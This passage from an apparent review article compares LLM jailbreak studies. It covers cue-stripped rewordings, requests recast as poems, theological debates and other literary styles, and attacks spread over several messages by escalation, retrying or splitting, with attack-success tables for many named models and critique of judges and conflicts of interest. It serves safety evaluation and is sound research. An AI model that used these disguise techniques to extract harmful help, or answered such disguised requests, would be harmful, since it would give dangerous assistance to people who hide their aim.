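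The effect is smaller for a model that sometimes fails, because the width of an ordinary confidence interval depends on the square root of the number of prompts. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, reports that 38 of its 200 questions were redundant, leaving the equivalent of 162. An interval that treats all 200 as independent is too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11. The same calculation for AdvBench gives √(520/207), or about 1.58.

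Repetition also affects studies that use only part of AdvBench, since a small random sample may contain several versions of one request. But it doesn't explain why models do so well on the benchmark, because the average ASR of 3.86% comes from the 207 prompts left after Golchin and Wetter removed the near-copies.

### Results with the cues removed

Golchin and Wetter gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a few examples and had it reword the requests. It replaced alarming words with neutral ones. If the people or situation in a request were themselves alarming, it could move the request to an invented setting, such as a game or a story. In the birthday-present example, the child might ask where a squirrel in a story would store its nuts if it lived in a house like hers.

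GPT-5.1 also rated the answers on two five-point scales, one for how harmful the answer was, given the aim of the original request, and one for how well its details would work in the real world. An answer to a reworded request counted as a success only if it scored in the top three levels on both scales. Answers to the original requests had to do so only for harm, so the reworded requests faced a stricter test. If a rewording had lost the original aim, the judge was supposed to give the answer a safer rating.

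The average ASR rose from 10.55% to 79.10% on HarmBench and from 3.54% to 88.06% on StrongREJECT. The StrongREJECT result is a useful check because Golchin and Wetter had developed their method on the other two datasets. It also shows how much the models differed:

| Model | ASR, original wording | ASR, cues removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.00% | 84.03% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.35% | 86.11% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.35% | 91.67% |
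| Kimi K2 | 0.69% | 83.68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.69% | 94.10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.04% | 73.96% |
| GLM 5.1 | 1.39% | 84.03% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.74% | 93.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.68% | 96.53% |
| Grok 4 | 20.49% | 93.40% |

When GPT-5.1 could see which rewordings had failed and try again, the success rates rose to between 90% and 100%.

The models' ranking on the original requests only loosely matches their ranking on the reworded ones, which makes direct prompts less useful even for comparing models. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.42, which could easily be chance with ten models. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the reworded requests best, but five models did better than it on the original ones. In an earlier version of the paper, which tested seven models on HarmBench, GPT-4o had the lowest ASR on the original requests, at 0.5%, and the highest on the reworded ones,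 at 89%.

The gap between models is also larger with the original wording than with the cues removed. Grok 4 answered about a fifth of the original StrongREJECT requests, and Gemini 3 Pro answered only one of them. A buyer who saw only those scores would reasonably conclude that Gemini 3 Pro was far safer. With the cues removed, their answer rates are about seven percentage points apart.

### Whether the judge can be trusted

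GPT-5.1 both reworded the requests and judged the answers, so if it missed that a rewording had lost the harmful aim, it might repeat the mistake when judging the answer. Golchin and Wetter had three human experts label a random sample of 100 answers. The judge agreed with the majority of the experts 90% of the time on harm and 94% of the time on practical use. Pairs of experts agreed with each other less often, 82% of the time on harm and 77% on practical use.

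These agreement figures don't show that the judge can recognise a safe answer, because most answers to the reworded requests were harmful. If the sample had a similar mix, a judge that called every answer unsafe would have agreed with the experts perhaps 80% to 90% of the time. The figures do limit how wrong the main result could be. Even if all ten disagreements on harm were safe answers that the judge had called unsafe, subtracting ten percentage points from the AdvBench result would leave an ASR of more than 75%.

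The test of practical use made almost no difference to the scores. On StrongREJECT, the judge rated more than 99% of the unsafe answers as practical. The experts mostly agreed with it, so this may be accurate. But nobody tried to carry out the advice, and the experts disagreed with each other almost a quarter of the time, which suggests that people find it hard to tell whether such advice would work.

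Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can affect results for reworded requests. They had three small models rephrase the 50 AdvBench requests over several rounds, and scored the results in different ways. Keyword matching, which counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, gave an average ASR of 88%, almost the same as Golchin and Wetter's figure. An LLM judge following StrongREJECT's scoring instructions gave 23%.

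The gap was even wider when Nguyen and colleagues translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Keyword matching gave an ASR of 96.0%, and the LLM judge gave 2.7%. Of 50 sampled final answers from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. Golchin and Wetter's judge should catch such failures, because it counts only answers that are both harmful and practical. Their 87.54% is therefore much better evidence than the 88% from keyword matching, though a second judge from another company would have made it more convincing.

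### Whether the missing words caused the rise

The rewording changed the vocabulary, made the aim less explicit and sometimes moved the request into fiction. Attackers already use fictional scenarios to get around refusals, so part of the rise may be due to the fiction. The averages combine the effects of all these changes. Separating them would require one version with neutral words and no fiction, and another with fiction that kept the alarming words.

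The closest independent test is Karne (2026), *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. Karne wrote three versions of each of 647 harmful requests from HarmBench, StrongREJECT and a third dataset. The blunt version stated the aim with nothing softened, the direct version stated it plainly, and the indirect version only implied it. Two LLM judges and two human annotators checked whether the versions kept the same intent. The annotators confirmed that they did, though they found the direct and blunt versions harder to tell apart.

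Karne sent every version to Google's open model Gemma-4-31B eight times and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once:

| Wording | Requests answered, out of 647 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 12 | 1.9% |
| Direct | 71 | 11.0% |
| Indirect | 340 | 52.6% |
| As in the original dataset | 60 | 9.3% |

The original prompts got about as many answers as the direct versions, which supports the view that these benchmarks test direct wording. Just making the aim less explicit raised the share of answered requests from 11.0% to 52.6%. Even with eight tries, this is well below the averages of 79% to 88% that Golchin and Wetter found. They tested different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that wording explains much of the rise and that fiction or other changes may explain some of the rest.

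Karne graded the answers against the original request to check whether the indirect versions asked for something less harmful, in which case answering them would not be a failure. The model always refused 344 of the requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer one. For 297 of these (86%), two separate graders both rated at least one answer harmful, so in most cases a softer version still got the help that the blunt one had asked for.

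Kwon found contrary evidence in small models. One refused every AdvBench prompt, with or without trigger words. Another refused 59% of the prompts without trigger words and 66% of the rest. If the prompts without trigger words still state their aim openly, Kwon's results are compatible with Karne's. Individual words may matter less than whether the whole request makes its purpose clear.

Golchin and Wetter conclude that triggering cues drive refusals far more than harmful intent does. But a phrase like "without getting caught" is also good evidence of intent, and it's reasonable for a model to treat a request more cautiously when the user admits to planning a crime. Refusing the original request is correct whether the cue or the intent prompted the refusal. The model fails when it doesn't recognise the same aim once it has to be inferred, at least for requests where the answer would be dangerous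 whoever asked.

### From reworded benchmarks to real attackers

Golchin and Wetter say that even fairly unskilled attackers avoid openly harmful language because they know the model will refuse. This is plausible, but they don't measure it, and the chat logs and misuse reports can't show how often it is true. Some people do ask directly, if only because they haven't thought about it or don't expect a refusal.

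Their result would matter even if most attackers asked directly. Suppose a share w of harmful requests have reworded phrasing and the rest look like AdvBench. Using the two AdvBench averages, the failure rate in use is:

failure rate = (1 − w) × 3.86% + w × 87.54%

At w = 10%, this gives 12.2%, about three times the benchmark score. The reworded requests account for more than half of the unsafe answers when w × 87.54 exceeds (1 − w) × 3.86, which means w is above roughly 4%. With Karne's figures for the original and indirect wording, the threshold is about 15%. Nobody knows the true value of w, but if it is above these thresholds, most of the failures come from prompts that the original benchmarks leave out.

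Golchin and Wetter tested HarmBench's 200 "standard" behaviours, which Mazeika and colleagues modelled on AdvBench and a similar dataset. They didn't use its 18 attack methods or another 100 behaviours that come with background text, such as a profile of a particular person, which Mazeika and colleagues had added to make the requests more realistic. The result therefore counts less against HarmBench itself than against developers or auditors who report a low ASR on the standard behaviours alone as evidence that a model is safe.

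Golchin and Wetter also suggest that the companies' private tests probably rely on the same cues, since those tests also find the models reasonably safe. This doesn't follow, because two tests can agree for different reasons. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, for instance, come from real users, so they may not rely on those cues. The rewording worked on every model, which is better evidence for a related claim, that the companies' safety training doesn't prepare models well enough for indirect requests.

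Both researchers work for Labelbox, which supplies AI developers with labelled data and the people to label it. Souly and colleagues hired five of its labellers to rate answers when they tested StrongREJECT's judge. *The AI Safety Illusion*, a post on the company's website, presents the findings to potential customers. Labelbox benefits if developers decide that the free public datasets aren't good enough. That is a reason to give extra weight to Karne's test at Columbia University, which found the same general pattern.

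The exact success rates are already out of date. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are 2024 models, and Golchin and Wetter had to switch from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 for the StrongREJECT test because the older model was no longer available. They also limited or turned off reasoning in several models because they judged that answering the requests didn't require it. Recognizing the purpose of a disguised request might well require reasoning, so the same models could do better with it turned on. Some newer models have resisted static attacks well in other tests. Karne's result with Gemma-4-31B suggests that the problem remained in September 2026, but that is a fairly small open model and may be easier to fool than the leading ones.

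Golchin and Wetter say they shared their findings with the companies concerned and helped improve the companies' products. Anyone who repeats the experiment with the same reworded prompts should therefore expect lower success rates. To find out whether a model has learned to recognise harmful aims in general, they would also need rewordings the companies have never seen.

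## AILuminate prompts rewritten as poems and other literary forms

Safety training probably misses many literary wordings. Icaro Lab, an Italian research group attached to the company DEXAI, had language models turn AILuminate prompts into poems, and later into five other literary and scholarly styles. The average attack success rate (ASR) rose from 8.08% to 43.07% with the poems, and from 3.84% to about 55% with the other styles.

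Few people who want help with something harmful are likely to ask in verse, so these results are weak evidence about the mix of prompts that attackers send. They are better evidence about robustness, meaning whether a model still refuses the same harmful request when it is written in a different form.

### One request in two forms

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) compared how models answered 1,200 AILuminate prompts, 100 for each of the 12 hazards, with how they answered the same prompts rewritten as poems. The researchers had the language model DeepSeek-R1 write the poems, telling it to keep each prompt's original aim and giving it five handwritten poems as examples of style. They discarded the poems that had drifted into another category of harm (under 1%). They sent both versions of each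 prompt once to each of 25 models from nine companies and collected about 60,000 answers. All the attacks were single-turn, and the models ran with their default safety settings.

Three open models judged the answers by majority vote. Five people also labelled a sample of 600 answers. Bisconti and colleagues report strong agreement between the people and the models but give no figure.

In this paired design, each poem has its own control, which is the prose version of the same request. If the poems and the prose had covered different subjects, a higher ASR might only have meant that the poems' subjects were easier. With N pairs, the change in ASR is:

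change in ASR = (b − c) / N

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the poem drew an unsafe answer, and c is the number in which only the prose did. Pairs with the same verdict on both versions cancel out. The average rise of 34.99 percentage points means b exceeded c by about 420 pairs per model. Bisconti and colleagues don't report b and c separately, so we don't know how many requests became safer in verse.

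### Differences between companies and harms

The size of the effect depended heavily on who made the model:

| Company | ASR, original prompts | ASR, poems | Rise in percentage points | Poems ÷ originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.90% | 72.04% | 62.15 | 7.3 |
| Google | 8.86% | 65.76% | 56.91 | 7.4 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 6.32% | 62.20% | 55.87 | 9.8 |
| Mistral AI | 21.89% | 70.65% | 48.76 | 3.2 |
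| Moonshot AI | 6.05% | 52.20% | 46.15 | 8.6 |
| Meta | 8.32% | 46.51% | 38.19 | 5.6 |
| xAI | 11.88% | 34.99% | 23.11 | 2.9 |
| OpenAI | 1.76% | 8.71% | 6.95 | 4.9 |
| Anthropic | 2.11% | 5.24% | 3.12 | 2.5 |
| All 25 models | 8.08% | 43.07% | 34.99 | 5.3 |

The paper's abstract mentions success rates up to 18 times higher in verse, but that ratio comes from a single model, Qwen3-Max, whose rate rose from 2.93% to 55.44%. The overall ratio is about five. Ratios can also mislead because they depend so much on the starting rate. OpenAI's ratio is close to the average, yet only about one poem in eleven got an unsafe answer from its models. Mistral's ratio is lower, but its models gave unsafe answers to most of the poems.

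The title's "universal" is also a slight exaggeration, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower ASR on the poems (0.60%) than on the original prompts (2.27%).

Models' ASRs on the original prompts still predicted fairly well how they would rank on the poems. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.77 across the 25 models, compared with 0.42 for the reworded StrongREJECT requests in Golchin and Wetter's experiment. The seven models with the lowest ASR on the original prompts, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, also had the seven lowest on the poems. But Qwen3-Max, which had the eighth-lowest ASR on the original prompts, differed from Claude Haiku 4.5 by less than one percentage point on those prompts and by almost 55 points on the poems.

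The attack success rate (ASR) rose for all 12 hazards. Privacy had the largest rise, from 8.07% to 52.78%, and sexual content the smallest, from 11.90% to 36.54%. For weapons capable of mass harm, the ASR rose from 6.81% to 45.13%. A gap in the training for one subject is unlikely to explain increases across all 12 hazards.

Bisconti and colleagues also wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, about weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI systems escaping control. These had an average ASR of 62%. (The paper's text gives 45–55% for the Claude models and 90–100% for the Gemini models, but its results table gives 10–45% and 75–100%.) The 62% is weaker evidence than the 43% because the handwritten poems have no prose versions for comparison. A table caption also calls them the "Top 20", which suggests the researchers may have picked them from a larger set.

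A later study from the same lab shows why the missing comparison matters. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled Qwen3-14B's answers to 20 pairs of poems and prose prompts, covering the same four kinds of risk. The model gave unsafe answers to seven of the poems and six of the prose prompts, so counting only the poems would have made the effect of verse look larger than it was.

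### Smaller models and missed meanings

Bisconti and colleagues found that smaller models refused more often than larger ones from the same company. Their main example is the GPT-5 family. On the handwritten poems, the ASR was 0% for GPT-5 nano, 5% for GPT-5 mini and 10% for GPT-5, but there were only 20 of these poems, so each 5-point difference is a single poem. The 1,200 machine-written poems are better evidence, and the order was the same on them, with ASRs of 1.47%, 3.73% and 6.14%. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, also had the lowest ASR of the three.

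The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had an ASR of 23.26% on the poems, against 8.94% for the much larger gpt-oss-120b, and Qwen3-32B did worse than Qwen3-Max. The Gemini models and Mistral's Small and Large models do fit the pattern, but the differences are slight. The three Gemini models were within two percentage points of each other, and Mistral Small was about four points below Mistral Large. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, later hid requests in short cyberpunk stories and found little difference by size, with an ASR of 66.4% for small models and 71.8% for large ones. (They give an overall ASR of 71.3% both for all 40 stories and for the ten that worked best, so the true average is unclear.)

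Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models that resisted verse may have failed to understand what the poems were asking for, or may refuse anything unusual. In either case, a low ASR would not show that the model recognised the harmful aim. Harmless poems would help separate these explanations, since a model that refuses anything unusual would refuse those too. Neither of the lab's two rewritings of AILuminate includes a harmless set.

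### Five other styles

Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, extended the test to 31 models, most of them newer than those in the poetry study. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite AILuminate prompts as cyberpunk tales, bureaucratic documents, fragmentary texts for interpretation, theological debates and stream-of-consciousness memoirs. Each rewritten prompt also includes a scholarly task for the model to do with the text. The results therefore reflect the combined effect of an unfamiliar style and an added task, while the poetry study came closer to changing only the style.

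The theological debates worked best, with an ASR of 64.68%, and the memoirs worst, with 36.83%. The paper gives two figures for all five styles together, 55.14% and 55.75%, so it reports the gap from the original prompts as both 51.3 and 51.9 percentage points. The higher figure is the simple average of the 31 models' rates. The lower is probably the rate across all answers pooled together, which would differ if some models had more usable answers than others. The paper also lists GPT-5.4 nano among its models but reports results for MiniMax M2.7 instead, though neither discrepancy affects the main finding.

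ASR again varied widely between models, from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's average of about 42% combines GPT-5.4, at 30.2%, with the two gpt-oss models, both above 55%. Weapons of mass harm had the highest ASR of the three broad risk areas, at 57.47%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave no unsafe answers in that area. The published percentages fit about 45 weapons prompts per model, so by the rule of three, the true failure rate of either Claude model in that area could be as high as nearly 7%.

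Five models appear in both studies, which makes it possible to check whether resistance to verse carries over to other styles:

| Model | ASR, original prompts (poetry study) | ASR, poems | ASR, five other styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.27% | 0.60% | 25.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.82% | 8.94% | 55.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.88% | 23.26% | 59.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.52% | 49.61% | 61.5% |
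| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.14% | 43.44% | 63.6% |

Resistance to poems carries over only in part to other literary forms. The studies used different rewriting models and slightly different judges, so small differences between their results mean little, but gpt-oss-120b resisted more than 90% of the poems and failed on more than half of the other rewrites. An auditor who added poems to a benchmark of direct prompts would still have badly overestimated how well this model copes with unfamiliar styles.

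### Why a change of style might work

When the poetry study came out, DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) reported that the reason for the effect was not entirely clear. Bisconti and colleagues propose that refusal training generalises less well than a model's other abilities. A model learns to read poetry from the huge amount of text in its initial training, but it learns to refuse from far fewer examples, mostly in ordinary prose. It can then understand a harmful poem and answer it without recognising it as something to refuse. Galisai and colleagues add that, in their own rewrites, the scholarly task may also give the model a legitimate-looking goal that competes with refusing.

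Sorokoletova and colleagues tested the first explanation on Qwen3-14B, whose ASR rose from 10.44% in prose to 46.92% in verse. They added and removed poetic devices one at a time, using 30 pairs for each test. Removing rhyme changed the result from unsafe to safe for five of 30 poems. Adding rhyme to prose changed it from safe to unsafe in seven of 30 cases, but in all seven, making the lines rhyme had meant replacing alarming words with milder ones. Separately putting the openly harmful terms back into the poems and taking them out of the prose changed the models' answers, while swapping fairly neutral words did not.

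Verse may therefore work partly by removing triggering cues, as Golchin and Wetter's rewording did. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because no single literary device accounted for the effect. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that it comes from many small irregularities together with the missing cues.

The researchers also looked at the model's attention patterns, which record how strongly it draws on each part of a prompt as it writes. A simple classifier could use these patterns to tell poems from prose 98.5% of the time. Within either form, similar classifiers correctly predicted whether the answer would be unsafe only about 66% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. So the model distinguishes poems from prose, and the failure happens somewhere after that. Attention is only one part of how a model works, though, and the signal that determines whether it refuses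 may lie elsewhere.

Grammar alone can also affect whether models refuse. *Mood Matters* (2026) found that models refused 100% of harmful requests phrased as commands and 98% of those phrased as statements, higher rates than for any other sentence form. Models also refused harmless requests most often in these two forms, at 25% for commands and 30% for statements, as one would expect if refusals depend partly on how a request is phrased.

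But an unfamiliar form doesn't always make harmful requests more likely to succeed. In an independent paired test, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026, *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*) sent five models 370 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, each in its original wording and four variations: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Average success rates barely changed. Only one of the 20 comparisons showed a statistically significant rise, for GPT-4o mini in Chinese, where responses to 24 requests became unsafe and responses to two became safe. By the formula above, that is a rise of (24 − 2) / 370, or 5.9 percentage points.

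Results for individual requests changed even though the averages were stable. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the 370 requests got a safe answer in the original wording but an unsafe answer in at least one of the other four. An attacker who tries several wordings needs only one to work, so these requests matter even when the average doesn't change. Zhou and colleagues repeated the original wording five times for two models, with randomness set to zero. No safe answer became unsafe, so chance is unlikely to explain the changes.

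Both this test and the poetry study included Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its ASR stayed level or fell under all four variations in this test, ending between 6.5% and 14.3%. In the poetry study, verse raised it from 10.15% to 66.73%. One explanation is that verse hides the alarming meaning of a prompt, while translation and paraphrase leave most of it visible. But indirect questions should hide it too, and they lowered DeepSeek-V3's ASR from 18.9% to 6.8%, the opposite of what Karne found with Gemma.

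The tests also differed in ways that could explain some of the contrast. Zhou and colleagues cut answers off at 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, and their judge counted only usable harmful content. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026), which studies requests respelled in another script, cites evidence that answer length alone can shift an ASR by up to 30 percentage points.

### Changes of meaning and doubtful verdicts

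A paired test works only if both versions ask for the same thing. Sorokoletova and colleagues, who also used DeepSeek-R1 to turn AILuminate prompts into verse, published the instructions they gave it. The model had to preserve the original intent but also make every poem ask for practical guidance. A prompt that only invites a model to agree with a hateful remark doesn't ask for guidance, so its poem might request something different. If the first study used similar instructions, its check for poems in the wrong category of harm would have missed this, because the poem would still be about hate. Requests for instructions may also be more likely to produce answers that a judge counts as unsafe.

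The poems in that later study were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose. Isolating the effect of verse would require a third version of each request, in plain prose as long as the poem. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that poems written by people or by a different model might give different results.

The judging raises further doubts. Bisconti and colleagues call their figures a likely lower bound because they judged conservatively. But their definition of an unsafe answer includes going along with a harmful request, which could cover an answer with no useful detail. Galisai and colleagues told their judges to choose "unsafe" whenever they were uncertain. Their judging instructions also left out the original request, so a judge couldn't check whether the model's answer served its aim. These choices probably affect the results for the rewrites more than those for the original prompts,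 because a long essay about an invented theological dispute is harder to classify than a short refusal.

The judges also overlapped with the models being tested. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the poems, answered them as one of the 25 models and served as one of the three judges. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the same three roles in the second study. A majority vote limits the effect of one biased judge, but Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by using a judge from Anthropic, whose models they didn't test.

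Judging errors would have to be very large to explain the whole effect. Suppose the judges caught every unsafe answer but wrongly flagged a quarter of the safe answers to the rewritten prompts. The true ASR would be (43.07 − 25) / 75, or about 24%, for the poems, and about 40% for the other styles. Both are still several times the rates for the original prompts.

Those low rates for the original prompts may make the models look safer than they are. The 1,200 AILuminate prompts are public, so developers could have trained their models to refuse them. In that case, part of the gap would come from that training and not from the change of style. Testing the models with default settings may also overstate the risk for some products, because a company that adds its own filters to a model might block poems that the model would answer.

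As with Labelbox, there is a commercial interest. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection Through Poetry* (2025) pointed out that most of the people who wrote the poetry study have ties to DEXAI, which sells services for ethical AI. The study discloses this affiliation, and its conclusion that regulators need more than static benchmarks would suit such a company. The independent test by Zhou and colleagues supports the point that one wording per request is too few, but it doesn't confirm the size of the poetry effect.

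### Poems as a test of robustness

A little evidence suggests that literary disguises have reached commercial products. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that the security company Sangfor runs alongside its customers' AI systems. The paper lists requests rewritten in classical Chinese among the new jailbreaks the filter had to learn to catch, but gives no count of these requests. Sangfor collects new techniques from research papers and internal tests as well as from customers, so this doesn't establish that attackers were using classical Chinese.

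If verse is as rare as it seems, it hardly affects the failure rate in real use. For example, if one harmful request in 1,000 were a poem and the rest resembled AILuminate's original prompts, poems would raise the overall failure rate by about 0.035 percentage points (0.001 × 34.99), based on the averages from the poetry study. A benchmark that aims only to match today's mix of prompts could reasonably leave poems out.

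Literary rewrites may be worth including in a benchmark because the mix of real adversarial prompts can change quickly. Attackers don't need any talent for poetry, since DeepSeek-R1 wrote each of the 1,200 poems in a single step.

Companies can also close a gap like this once they know about it. In an earlier study cited by *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 83.49% of requests in Kiswahili. The 2026 paper found that translation into languages with little training data now rarely works on its own. Poems may also stop working, but that might prove little about other styles. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly all the poems and still failed on a quarter of the prompts in other styles.

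The two Icaro Lab studies don't cover the leading models of late 2026. The newest models in the second study include GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which their makers have since replaced. Newer models won't necessarily do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were both recent when Galisai and colleagues tested them, but the attack success rates for the two models differed by more than 70 percentage points.

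## Attacks spread over several messages

A benchmark made of single messages can include a request rewritten as a poem, but it can miss an attack spread over a conversation, because each message may be harmless on its own and only the sequence harmful. For example, a child looking for hidden presents could ask a series of harmless questions about cupboards. If a benchmark tested each question separately, it would correctly mark every answer as safe, and an assistant could get a perfect score even though its answers together revealed where the presents were.

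*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a split-up request as a list of smaller requests that achieve a harmful aim together but not individually. By that definition, the attack success rate (ASR) on the separate parts is 0% even if the model answers all of them. Adding thousands more single messages to the test wouldn't change this.

### Escalating, retrying and splitting

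In gradual escalation, a conversation starts on an innocent subject and moves toward a harmful one, with each message building on the model's earlier answers. The last message may be openly harmful and might be refused if sent alone, so a test has to run the whole conversation.

After a refusal, an attacker may send the request again, perhaps reworded. Each attempt may look just like a benchmark prompt, so a single-turn test can cover the wording, but it doesn't account for the number of attempts.

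Splitting hides the attacker's aim most completely. The attacker asks for pieces of work that look unrelated, then combines the results. The pieces don't have to share a conversation, an account or a model, so a model that answers one of them may have no evidence of the aim. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the attacker who set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He asked ChatGPT questions such as whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, rather than how to build a bomb.

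### Human attackers against automated tests

By 2024, developers were reporting that automated single-turn attacks almost never succeeded against their new defences. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested four of these defences against experienced human red teamers, who could hold a conversation with the model. Each person had up to 30 minutes for each of 240 HarmBench behaviours.

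Against three of the four defences, human attackers succeeded on a share of the behaviours 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than six automated attacks combined. Against the fourth, CYGNET, human attackers succeeded on 70.4% of the behaviours, although its developers had reported 0% for automated attacks. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one message.

This experiment replaced software with people and, at the same time, single messages with conversations. Up to three people could also try to elicit each behaviour. Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two sets of numbers. Later work suggests that the extra messages weren't always necessary, since multi-turn attacks condensed into one message often worked as well as the original conversations, or better (*M2S*, 2025). The human attackers' skill probably explains part of their success.

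### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) ran single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Both researchers work for Cisco, which sells AI security products. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts and about 466 multi-turn attacks. Many of the single-turn prompts already used tricks such as impersonation and paraphrase, so the study did not compare multi-turn attacks with direct prompts. The multi-turn attacker adapted to the model's answers and used five types of strategy, including gradual escalation, role-play and reframing a refused request.

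These nine models include all eight whose two scores differed by more than 15 percentage points:

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
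| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast (without reasoning) had almost the same attack success rate (ASR) on single-turn prompts. When attacks were spread over several messages, Nova 2 Lite had the lowest ASR of all 15 models and Grok had the highest. A buyer who saw only the single-turn scores would not have known about this difference.

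Single-turn scores were still somewhat informative about multi-turn results. All five Claude models had single-turn ASRs below 4%, and their multi-turn ASRs, from 11.16% to 16.20%, were also among the lower ones. Small differences between the Claude models mean little, since the attacks on each model came from only about 97 conversations.

ASR varied much more between models than between families of attack. Across all the models, gradual escalation had the lowest ASR, at 20.04%, and role-play had the highest, at 29.89%. Within each attack family, the gap between the most and least resistant models was at least 79 percentage points. Turning on reasoning also made a difference, cutting Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn ASR by about half.

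### Why some differences are negative

A negative difference means that Cisco's single-turn attacks worked more often on that model than its multi-turn attacks did. It doesn't show that long conversations make a model safer. Conley and Chang don't say that the two sets ask for the same harmful things, and Cisco's team chose some prompts because they had high success rates. The Nova models may just be weak against certain single-message tricks. To isolate the effect of conversation, a tester would have to put each request both in a single message and in a conversation, as the poetry study did with prose and verse.

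How Cisco counts successes may also explain part of the gap. It reports the share of attacks that succeed, and the average conversation contained about 4.8 attacks. If Nova 2 Lite's 7.89% success rate applied independently to each attack, at least one attack would succeed in about 33% of conversations, which is almost the same as its single-turn ASR. The real figure is probably lower because attacks within one conversation are probably related, but counting by conversation would still shrink the gap.

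Rankings can change between single-prompt and multi-message tests because a single disguised prompt tests whether the model sees through the disguise. A conversation also tests whether the model notices where the exchange is heading and keeps refusing when the user pushes back.

Cisco has an interest in these results, since customers who distrust published scores are more likely to pay for further testing and protection. But academic work also finds large multi-turn effects. The automated attacker in *AutoAdv* (2025) succeeded 35% of the time in one turn and 86% over five. *Automating Deception* (2025) found that including the conversation history raised the ASR by up to 32 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT models, and that model families differed substantially.

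The size of a multi-turn result depends heavily on how the test is run. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, compared five published attack methods on 159 HarmBench behaviours. They first gave each method its usual settings, with up to 50 messages to the model, and its usual judge. They then limited every method to ten messages, required three judges to agree that an attack had worked, or did both. For GPT-5, the ASRs were:

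| Attack method | Usual settings and judge | Ten messages, usual judge | Usual settings, three judges | Ten messages, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Under the strictest conditions, Crescendo, which escalates gradually, rose from last place to second, and the gap between the best and worst methods shrank from 57 points to about 18. Requiring three judges to agree probably misses some real successes, so the strictest figures may be too low. Even so, an attack success rate of 81% for GPT-5 would badly mislead someone who didn't know that the attacker had 50 messages and a lenient judge.

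Fixed sets of conversations are easier to repeat than live attacks. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares five such sets by number of distinct harmful aims. Its own set is the largest, with 2,665 aims and 10,389 scripted conversations. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2026) collected 1,364 adversarial conversations in Italian for *Guarding the Guardrails*. But a script sends the same next message whatever the model answers, so it is a static attack. If a model refuses the second message, the third may continue as though the model had helped.

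Song and colleagues also kept conversations that had already worked on other models. A high attack success rate on MultiBreak therefore partly reflects this selection, which is the reverse of the problem with AdvBench.

### How the number of attempts changes the score

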